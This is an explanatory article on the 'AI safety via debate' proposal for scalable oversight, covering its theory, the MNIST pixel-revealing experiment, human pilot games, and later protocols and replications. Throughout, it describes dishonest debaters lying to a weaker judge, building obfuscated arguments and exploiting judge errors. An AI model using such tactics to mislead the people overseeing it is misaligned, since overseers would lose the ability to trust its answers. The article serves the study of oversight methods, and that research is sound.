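# "AI safety via debate" (2018): the proposal, its MNIST experiment and later tests

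## What did the 2018 paper propose, and why might debate help a weaker judge?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, typically a person, and training rewards whichever system the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* on 2 May of that year, when all three worked at OpenAI. OpenAI published a post for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), a day later. Most of the paper is theory and thought experiment. Its one measured experiment was a game about handwritten digits, in which debate raised a weak image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

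The proposal addresses a limit of human feedback. Developers can train a system on a task that people cannot perform, as long as people can recognise success. For example, few engineers could write down the joint movements for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one. When the rater cannot tell a good result from a bad one, training on human approval rewards whatever looks right. OpenAI gave the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty as giving accurate feedback when judges have limited skill and time. Debate is the most widely known protocol for scalable oversight, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable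 Oversight Mechanisms* (2025).

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

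The agents choose their own answers, and the judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The agents learn through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself and improves as its opponent improves. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go this way. After training, a user needs only the answer given before the debate, so the debate itself can be skipped. The natural comparison is consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it.

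Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a competent opponent can defeat a liar, and honesty should prevail at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They treated the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They also hoped that training would reach such an equilibrium and stay there, but described how it might not. Once both agents are honest, they have no lies to expose and could lose the habit of exposing them. One agent could then start lying again and win for a while. OpenAI conceded that no theory guarantees that self-play will reach optimal play.

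### Why one line of argument might be enough

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, but nobody can tell from that alone whether a better place exists. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because this judge might have felt sure of Bali, and then of Alaska, before hearing the next fact.

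The complete case for any destination is a huge tree of places, objections and replies. A debate follows only one path through this tree, but the path is informative because the agents choose it. If Alice opens with a poor destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so against a strong Bob she wins only by opening with the best. The branches Bob considered but didn't take are also evidence. For the same reason, an agent that switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people don't discuss things this way, but they had in mind fully trained agents that already use their best arguments. Similarly, a Go novice can't assess a champion's move, but can count the score after two strong players have played the game out.

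All of this depends on having enough rounds and a strong opponent, since the judge learns very little from a weak Bob's silence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a toy version in which each argument reveals one feature of the world and the judge updates perfectly on what it sees. If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough because an honest player can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does, but success isn't guaranteed with fewer rounds.

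### From direct judging to PSPACE

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

When H answers a question q alone, written H(q), the questions it can settle form the class P. If one agent, Alice, can supply evidence x for H to check, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. This gives the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, like a completed sudoku. If an opponent, Bob, can then reply with y, Alice wins only if she has an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for *every* y. Further turns continue this alternation between "there is a move" and "for every reply", and each adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the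 number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in turn-limited Go belongs to PSPACE, and so does simulating a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps.

Formally, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem (Theorem 1). The proof is two lines long because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of alternating moves.

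In the theorem, the problem comes first and the judge is then chosen to suit it, so the result doesn't establish whether any particular person is a suitable judge. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs and that both players always find the best move, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy.

The paper's example is counting primes, shown here with a small range. There are six primes between 1 and 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, she must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and the halving continues.

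| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged her there instead. The judge has done only four additions and one primality test. For the numbers up to 2^100, a hundred rounds would be enough.

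The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their construction, Alice writes out every step of the judge's own computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. Identifying one step among m takes log₂ m bits, and the check takes three more. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate around 20 bits for a question of a million bits. That is the minimum for a question in which every bit matters; by their formula, a judge's computation of a trillion steps would need about 43. However, the result still assumes all-powerful debaters, as the 2018 paper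 did, and *Debate is efficient with your time* lists limited debaters as an open problem.

### When the honest player cannot find the flaw

In every round of the prime game, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and for numbers up to 2^100 that means counting primes over enormous ranges. The theorem assumes he can do this, but a real AI system could not. If Bob guessed instead, he would reach the number 15 in only one game out of sixteen.

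Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this was a practical problem. They had people debate physics questions under a structured version of the rules, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", one that both sides knew was wrong somewhere but neither could say where. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof.

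Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than checking a primality proof. The judge had no such clue with the physics arguments. A debater could build one of those by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had an even chance of being true if it were wrong, arguing for it, and repeating. After enough repetitions, a false answer rests on many plausible claims, several of them false. Barnes and Christiano concluded, contrary to the original hope, that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the same computing power could verify. In that case, they reasoned, the debaters may as well write out the whole proof and have a checker read it.

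Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that the whole argument must be written out, but reduce the human labour needed to check it. Alice produces the full argument, Bob points to one step as faulty, and people judge only that step. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might exclude a study and state a 75% probability that a human rater would find it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them find it flawed. The honest side needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The guarantee holds only if people could check the argument line by line, given enough time, and if the debaters can predict human judgments.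 Where those judgments vary from rater to rater, small shifts in them must not change the final answer much. The protocol also gives up the ability to probe arguments too long for anyone to write down, which was the attraction of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to zooming in on one part of a large argument, but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of looking for the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she scores more the further off he was. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only a tenth,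 and another round of the same kind leaves him off by a hundredth. Alice therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where neither player can find it.

This protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. An honest Alice wins if she has a stable argument whose parts she can answer. An honest Bob wins on average over many questions using not much more computation than Alice, though the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The protocol rejects true arguments that depend on every detail, along with false ones. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

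*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to that protocol that makes the drawback easier to see. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of 99 do. If most papers actually don't support the claim, she has misdescribed at least 17 of those 66, so Bob catches her about one time in four by checking one of them at random. If she says 50 of 99, a single misdescribed paper overturns the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses. With this change, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average.

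Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such decompositions while treating human judgment as a black box, something one can consult but not look inside. An argument is as sensitive as possible when every step must be correct, as in the prime game. Both of Alice's counts must be right in every round, so if Bob samples, he again has only one chance in sixteen of succeeding. Repeating the game until he succeeds takes about as much work as checking every number.

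This kind of robustness may make the second debater unnecessary. In classical theory, a single untrusted prover can already convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment, but the debate theorem still holds. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give this as the reason theorists turned to two debaters. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and they built single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

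A guarantee about optimal play is also of little use if training never finds that play. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might avoid trying certain good counterarguments, so that training never rewards them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop the assumption that the debaters know the judge's standards in advance. Their debaters learn from one verdict per question and never see the true answer. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong answers add little more than k mistakes in the long run. Occasional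 errors by the judge can thus become frequent errors in the system it trains. Irving and colleagues had already worried that human judges might simply believe what they want to hear.

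## How did the MNIST game and the human pilot work, and what did they find?

In 2018 no AI system could hold a serious argument in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures. The debaters saw a whole image and the judge saw only a few points of it. This difference in information represented the difference in ability between debaters and judge that debate is meant to overcome. In the version they measured, the image was a handwritten digit, the judge was a small neural network, and the debaters were search programs that needed no training. The experiment therefore tested what happens when the debaters already play well, not whether training teaches them to. Irving and colleagues also tried a version, only informally, in which people argued about photographs of cats and dogs.

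### The judge

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels and showing one numeral from 0 to 9 in white on black. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, here the ten digits. Classifiers that see the whole image get more than 99% of MNIST right, so Irving and colleagues had to limit how much of the image theirs saw.

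Each judge was a convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, taken from a TensorFlow tutorial with only its input changed. The network received one grid marking which pixels were visible and another giving their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. One judge was trained on four visible pixels per image and another on six, chosen at random each time from the nonzero pixels, which lie on the digit's strokes and not on the black background. Training took 50,000 batches of 128 images for the four-pixel judge and 30,000 for the six-pixel judge. On random pixels, the four-pixel judge then named the right digit 48.2% of the time and the six-pixel judge 59.4%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing.

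Irving and colleagues kept the judge frozen from then on. They thought that training it alongside the debaters would spoil the test, because such training requires knowing the true answers during the game, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The judge network gives each digit a logit, a raw score that is higher for digits it rates as more likely. Differences between logits correspond to ratios between probabilities. If 5 has a logit of 2 and 6 has a logit of 1, the judge rates 5 about 2.7 times as likely as 6.

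### One game

If the image shows a 5, the honest player has to defend 5 and the liar names a false digit, such as 6. They then take turns revealing one stroke pixel each until the judge has seen six in total (or four). Neither player can misreport a pixel, so the liar can mislead only by choosing which ones to show. "Each pixel is the argument," Irving said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

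In a sample game from OpenAI's post, the liar claims that a 5 is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where both digits have a stroke. The honest player replies with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge picks 5. Irving and colleagues suggested that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, six pixels, half chosen by the honest player and half by the liar, should help the judge more than six random ones.

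The judge receives the revealed pixels once, at the end, without being told who revealed which pixel or what either player claimed. The winner is the player whose digit has the higher logit, and the other eight digits don't count. If the honest player claims 5 and the other player claims 6, the honest player wins even if the judge scores 8 highest, 5 second and 6 third. A later reworking of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, also tried judges that could see the claim, since a real supervisor would normally see the answer under discussion.

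In the full proposal, the agents choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues instead assigned the honest and lying roles because this made the result easier to interpret. If the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

### How the players chose their pixels

Both players chose pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used in the Go program AlphaGo. Before each move, the program explores a tree of the pixels it could reveal and the possible replies by simulating the rest of the game 10,000 times. At the end of each simulation, called a rollout, it runs the judge on the revealed pixels and counts the result for or against the moves that led there. The player then reveals the pixel that the search tried most often.

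To decide which branch to follow during a rollout, the paper gives this formula, and the program picks the pixel with the highest value:

U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the current position, a is a candidate pixel, and the constant c was 1. N(s, a) is the number of earlier rollouts that chose a from that position, and the sum under the root counts the rollouts for all candidates. P is a starting estimate of how promising a move is. A trained network would normally supply it, but here it was 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels, so every move started with the same estimate. The formula favours moves the search has tried less often. In an image with 100 nonzero pixels, after 10,000 rollouts, an untried pixel would score 0.01 × 100 / 1 = 1, while one tried 99 times would score 0.01 × 100 / 100 = 0.01.

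The paper gives only the exploration term, U, of a rule it cites from AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that taught itself to play. AlphaGo Zero adds U to the average result of earlier rollouts through the same move, so that the search also returns to moves that have done well. The experiment presumably did this too, because with U alone the search would spread its rollouts evenly and the "most tried" pixel would be close to a random choice.

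The players could query the actual judge on the actual image thousands of times before each move, a large advantage over any debater that has to learn. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that perform as well on new examples as on training examples. Play was still not perfect, because an image with 100 nonzero pixels has about 1.2 billion different sets of six pixels, and 10,000 rollouts at the first move can only sample them.

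### Precommitment and the results

The liar could choose any of nine false digits. To find the best choice, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each one, and the liar won the image if it won any of the nine games.

This way of scoring slightly favours the liar, because the search is partly random and sometimes makes mistakes. If each lie had a 2% chance of winning through a mistake by the honest player, at least one of the nine would succeed on about 17% of images. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played each game three times with different random seeds and averaged the results for each lie, which makes 27 games per image for each order of play. Averaging raised the honest player's win rate from 83.8% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 87.7% to 88.9% with six.

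The experiment also included a version without precommitment, in which the liar doesn't name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten logits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The liar can aim for an 8 and switch to a 3 if the honest player's pixels make an 8 look unlikely. The honest player must therefore use the same few pixels to counter all nine wrong digits, whereas precommitment lets them choose pixels to counter the one the liar named.

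| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

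The headline result compares the six-pixel judge's accuracy on random pixels with the honest player's win rate under precommitment. Much of the gain depends on precommitment, which raises the honest player's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Going from six pixels to four lowers that win rate by only 3.7 points with precommitment, compared with 14.7 without it. When the honest player moves first with four pixels and the liar is free to switch, the honest player wins 51.0% of the time, less than three points above the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Irving and colleagues called precommitment crucial and considered it closer to the debate they had in mind.

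The side that moved second did better in every condition. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. A player with a winning strategy for moving first can also use it when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel and responding only to the earlier ones. This works because the judge's verdict depends only on which pixels are visible at the end, not on the order in which they appeared. The reverse doesn't hold, because the second player chooses the last pixel after seeing all of the opponent's, and the opponent can't respond to it. The limits of the search probably also help the second player, since 10,000 rollouts are enough to try every option when there is one move to make and 95 pixels are left. Precommitment shrinks the advantage of moving second from 17.4 points to 2.9 with four pixels, and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six.

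### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

With six pixels and precommitment, the liar won 11.1% of the time. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. By contrast, the judge's errors on random pixels showed no clear pattern.

Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. In the sample game, calling the 5 a 6 was a poor lie because the 5 had a stroke where a 6 has none. An 8, however, has strokes in nearly all the places where a 5 does. The gaps on the 5's sides distinguish it from an 8, but the honest player isn't allowed to reveal them. A single black pixel from one of those gaps could have refuted the lie. The honest player lost these games because the rules excluded the evidence it needed, not because the judge misread good evidence.

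### Cat or dog?

For the human version, Irving and colleagues built a website that shows a photograph of a cat or a dog to two debaters but not to the judge. They recommended assigning the honest and dishonest roles at random, because otherwise both debaters might choose to be honest. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photo, and the judge sees only the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel during the game, and these pixels are the only evidence the judge knows to be true.

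Each debater's single-pixel reveal works mainly as a threat. If Alice says that a pixel is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can treat her claim as true. So Alice can describe many pixels without using her own reveal.

In the paper's example, the photo shows a cat and Alice says so. She draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the photo shows a dog, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that if this were grass, there would be green at the rectangle's top or bottom. Bob needs another lie to explain this, and each new lie has to fit everything he has already said. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

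Irving and colleagues reported that, as long as the players knew how to play, lying was "extremely difficult" and the honest player usually won. They published no win rate or count of games and left formal trials to future work. In the podcast interview ten months later, Irving said they had run only a "very small, informal number" of all-human debates.

The honest player may also have won because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, describes how a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the photo as possible. The honest player just describes what is there, while the liar has to make up a consistent animal. To be fair to the liar, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. An AI system might have no such difficulty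 lying, so a human liar's hesitation is poor evidence about debates between machines. For this reason, Irving and Askell were wary of running a full trial without help from social scientists on its design.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with less encouraging results. In the first, even the layperson who was present believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

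### What one player found

People outside OpenAI tried the cat-or-dog game too. A seminar at the University of Cambridge asked its audience to bring laptops to play it. Within about a week of the paper's release, one player had written up several games online. This player won a good number of them and became more optimistic about debate, but ran into problems that the paper's example doesn't show.

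One problem was expertise. A debater arguing honestly that the photo showed a tortoiseshell cat could point out that dogs never have that colouring. A judge who didn't know this would have to take the debater's word for it, and a liar could invent a similar rule about cats that the judge couldn't disprove from any pixel in the photo. In another game, both debaters agreed that the animal had a colouring found only in dogs, apparently because the one arguing for a cat didn't know that cats never have it.

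Single pixels also settled fewer disputes than the player had expected. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one pale pixel might be a whisker or just light reflecting off dark fur. Pupils worked better because if one debater draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, they must disagree about whether at least one pixel is part of the pupil. The honest player usually won after locating the eyes and nose, but with one photo of a cat, the player thought a liar could place the nose on the animal's chest and claim the animal was a chocolate Labrador.

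The game is harder to judge when the debaters agree about a pixel but not about what it means. If one says a dark patch is the nose and the other says it is dark fur, revealing the pixel confirms only that the patch is dark. The player expected the same problem in debates that don't involve images. Two sides debating whether a drug lengthens or shortens life, for example, might accept the same findings but draw opposite conclusions, and the judge might then need as much expertise as the debaters.

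Another reader repeated the paper's point that a debater can describe any number of pixels under the threat that the opponent will expose any false one. The player answered that small lies can slip through. If a debater calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing it won't convince a judge who has nothing to compare it with. In one game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel and said it was part of the pupil. The colour was real, but the interpretation was false, and the opponent showed this by revealing an almost black pixel right next to it.

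The reader suggested having the debaters give exact colour values. The player accepted that honesty would then win if the debate's length didn't matter, because both debaters could dictate the entire image and the honest one could reveal a pixel that the liar had got wrong. But the judge would have to hear two complete descriptions, and debate is supposed to save the judge's time. The reader largely agreed with the player about disputed inferences. An honest debater might be able to teach the judge, for instance by citing a textbook passage, but the reader had no solution where that was impossible. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged a similar difficulty, since people often reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to steps a judge could check.

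The player also worried that a liar could make five arguments when the honest side could disprove only one. Irving and colleagues had a rule that disproving one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win, however many others remain. They expected some judges to find this unnatural and to keep believing a liar's most moving argument after a weaker one was disproved. The rule also depends on the honest side being able to disprove at least one argument, which it can't always do when the dispute is about interpretation.

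In one game at the player's office, the picture was an ambiguous drawing that one debater thought was a cat and the other thought was a dog. Both believed they had been assigned to lie, so each argued for the opposite of what they thought. The animal had a pink, triangular nose like a cat's and fur drawn more like a dog's, and neither debater had any reason to deny either feature. The player feared that debate would be much less effective when there is real uncertainty, which is also when people would most want its help.

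## Do the MNIST figures show that debate itself helps?

Irving and colleagues attribute the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% to the images, which they think contain more convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. The results give this explanation some support, but the gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of pixels was not the only thing that changed.

### Where the gain came from

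Naming a digit from random pixels and judging debates about it would be the same test if the pixels stayed the same throughout. To name the digit, the judge must rank the right one above all nine others. Each debate compares it with only one other digit, but the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one success, so the right digit still had to beat all nine.

With precommitment, the honest player could show different pixels against each lie. For example, a player defending a 5 could show the top right corner against a 6 and the upper left stroke against a 3. Changing the pixels helps only if they are chosen well. If new pixels were drawn at random for each game, and the true digit had a 90% chance of winning each one, it would win all nine games, one against each wrong digit, only 39% of the time.

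The games without precommitment allow a cleaner comparison with random pixels. In both cases the judge picks one digit out of ten from a single set of six pixels, and the only difference is that in the debate games two opponents chose the pixels. This raises accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%, a gain of 15.0 points. Making the liar name its false digit in advance adds another 14.5. With four pixels, the opponents' choice of pixels adds 11.5 points and precommitment adds 25.5, more than two thirds of the total gain.

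Precommitment is a legitimate part of debate, and Irving and colleagues connect it to why short debates might work at all, since a declared position reduces the number of arguments the other side has to cover. But with precommitment, the 88.9% measures how often the true digit wins all nine of its separate debates, averaged over who moves first, rather than how accurately a judge names digits.

The 74.4% accuracy is the better evidence for the idea about convincing pixels, because the judge did better than with random pixels even though half of the pixels came from a player trying to mislead it.

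### What the experiment took for granted

Part of the honest debater's advantage came from the judge's training. Irving and colleagues trained the judge on correctly labelled images, so it could roughly match strokes to digits before any debate began. A person judging a question that nobody can answer has had no such training and may start with a firm belief in the wrong answer. OpenAI's post listed debates on value-laden questions with biased human judges among future experiments.

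The honest player's wins establish honesty as the best strategy only for the images on which that player beat every lie. On the other images, a perfect player might do better by lying, for example by calling a 5 an 8. Both players also had direct access to the judge. Trained debaters would instead have to predict what will convince the judge, and an honest one could lose simply by predicting badly.

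The judge also lacked information, not reasoning ability, because a similar network that sees the whole image doesn't need debaters. But someone checking a thousand-page proof may have every page and still miss the error. The digit game had no chain of reasoning for the judge to follow and no false statement to catch, so it had no equivalent of an obfuscated argument.

The largest gap is in the baseline, where the judge sees random pixels that nobody chose in order to persuade it. The practical alternative to debate is consultancy, in which one agent can claim any digit and picks all six pixels to support its claim. If consultancy would have raised the judge's accuracy just as much, the opponent in the debate contributed nothing. The 2018 figures can't show whether it would have. They also don't show whether accuracy holds up as the players become more persuasive, since all the published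 games used the same 10,000 rollouts per move.

### The 2019 replication

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, a short research programme, rebuilt the experiment in 2019 and varied the players' strength from random choice to 100,000 rollouts per move. They tried ten pixels as well as four and six. Their win rates were close to the originals, although they used a more standard tree search.

Moving second was a very large advantage when the search was weak, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the search got stronger. The team inferred that it came mainly from the limits of the search, and less from the chance to react to the opponent.

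The honest player did somewhat worse on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. These pictures have far more non-black pixels than the digits, so players have roughly ten times as many options per move and the search covers less of the game.

The replication's results for strong players are imprecise. Search takes a lot of computation, so the team tested random players on 10,000 images but players with 10,000 or 100,000 rollouts on only 100 images. With 100 images, a true win rate of 85% could easily be measured as anything from 78% to 92%. The replication is therefore better evidence for the general pattern in the 2018 results than for any particular figure.

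The team also trained a system on the verdicts of debates, which the 2018 paper had only proposed. A neural network saw a whole digit and predicted a label. A debater then defended that label against an opponent who was free to switch lies, and the network learned from the label only if its side won. Training was stable, and the trained network's accuracy was considerably higher than the honest player's win rate in the debates it learned from. The team thought that some of the judge's errors had cancelled out, which is plausible if the errors are scattered. When some 5s pass as 3s and others as 6s, the most common label for a 5 is still 5. The errors would not cancel if the same lie kept working, such as calling 5s 8s.

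This experiment shows that the training loop can run, but it is only weak evidence for debate. To save computing time, the debaters used 100 rollouts per move, and "AI safety via debate" reports that training on such games gives about the same result as training on games with randomly chosen pixels. The network received no true labels, but it was graded by a judge trained on them.

### Winning debates and choosing the truth

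A win rate doesn't measure how often good players would choose the true answer, which is what matters in the full proposal because the agents there pick their own answers.

Suppose an image shows a 5, and in debates about it a player claiming 8 beats one claiming 5, 3 beats 8, 5 beats 3, and all three beat every other digit. The 2018 scoring counts this image as a win for the liar, because one lie defeats the truth. But 8 loses to 3, so perfect players would choose among the three digits at random and name the true one a third of the time. The win rate can also mislead when the order of moves decides the game. If the player claiming 5 beats the one claiming 8 when moving second but loses when moving first, the 2018 scoring averages the two results and counts half a win. Players who don't know in advance who will start have no reason to prefer 5 to 8, so they might always say 8.

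Kovařík and Carey therefore judge a debate by the error of the answers that optimal players would give. In their toy model, based on the MNIST game, answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Going second is never a disadvantage in this model, even with perfect play, and that leaves a range of equally good answers. Suppose the judge ends at 0.6 if the debater arguing for a high number goes first, and at 0.7 if that debater goes second. Every answer from 0.6 to 0.7 is then optimal. If the truth is 0.65, the debate can be wrong by at most 0.05, but if the truth is 0.9, it can be wrong by 0.3 even when both debaters play perfectly.

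The replication team considered a similar measure for MNIST but didn't have the computing power to calculate it properly.

### Debate against a consultant

A 2026 reworking of the game measured the chosen answers directly and added a consultant, which the original experiment lacked. It divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. Players may reveal dark cells as well as bright ones, so they can now use the gap in the side of a 5 as evidence. The first agent claims whichever digit will earn it the highest score, whether or not that digit is correct. In consultancy, it also picks all four cells. In debate, it picks two, and an opponent picks the other two to lower the judge's score for the claim. The programs check every possible sequence of moves, so they make no search errors.

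The experimenters used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so only more intricate patterns distinguish the classes.

They could also weaken an agent by having it choose at random among its best few options instead of always taking the best one. At the weakest setting, the cells are completely random, and the agent claims the class that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Debate and consultancy are then the same, because nobody is selecting evidence and the answer depends only on the judge's average ratings.

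The judge in the results below was trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018. The first column of figures gives the judge's own accuracy on one random set, and the others give how often the claimed or predicted class was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Images | One random set of four cells | Average over all sets | Consultancy, full strength | Four-turn debate, full strength | Classifier that sees everything |
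|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. The consultant searches tens of thousands of sets of cells for the one that makes the judge most confident in some answer, and the most extreme verdicts are often flukes. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the strongest consultant was right less often than the judge was when shown four random cells. In debate, an opponent picks half the cells, which can stop the agent from assembling such a misleading set.

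Debate looks much less helpful when compared with averaging the judge's opinions. Measured against one random set, as in 2018, debate seems to add almost 35 points on MNIST. Averaging gives all but 1.8 of those points, with no opponent and no choice of evidence. Even when debate could use whatever strength suited it best, it beat the average by only 2.9 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one on the other four. Irving and colleagues didn't report such an average for their own judge, so we don't know how much of their 29.5-point gain it would have matched, but the new figures suggest it could be a large part.

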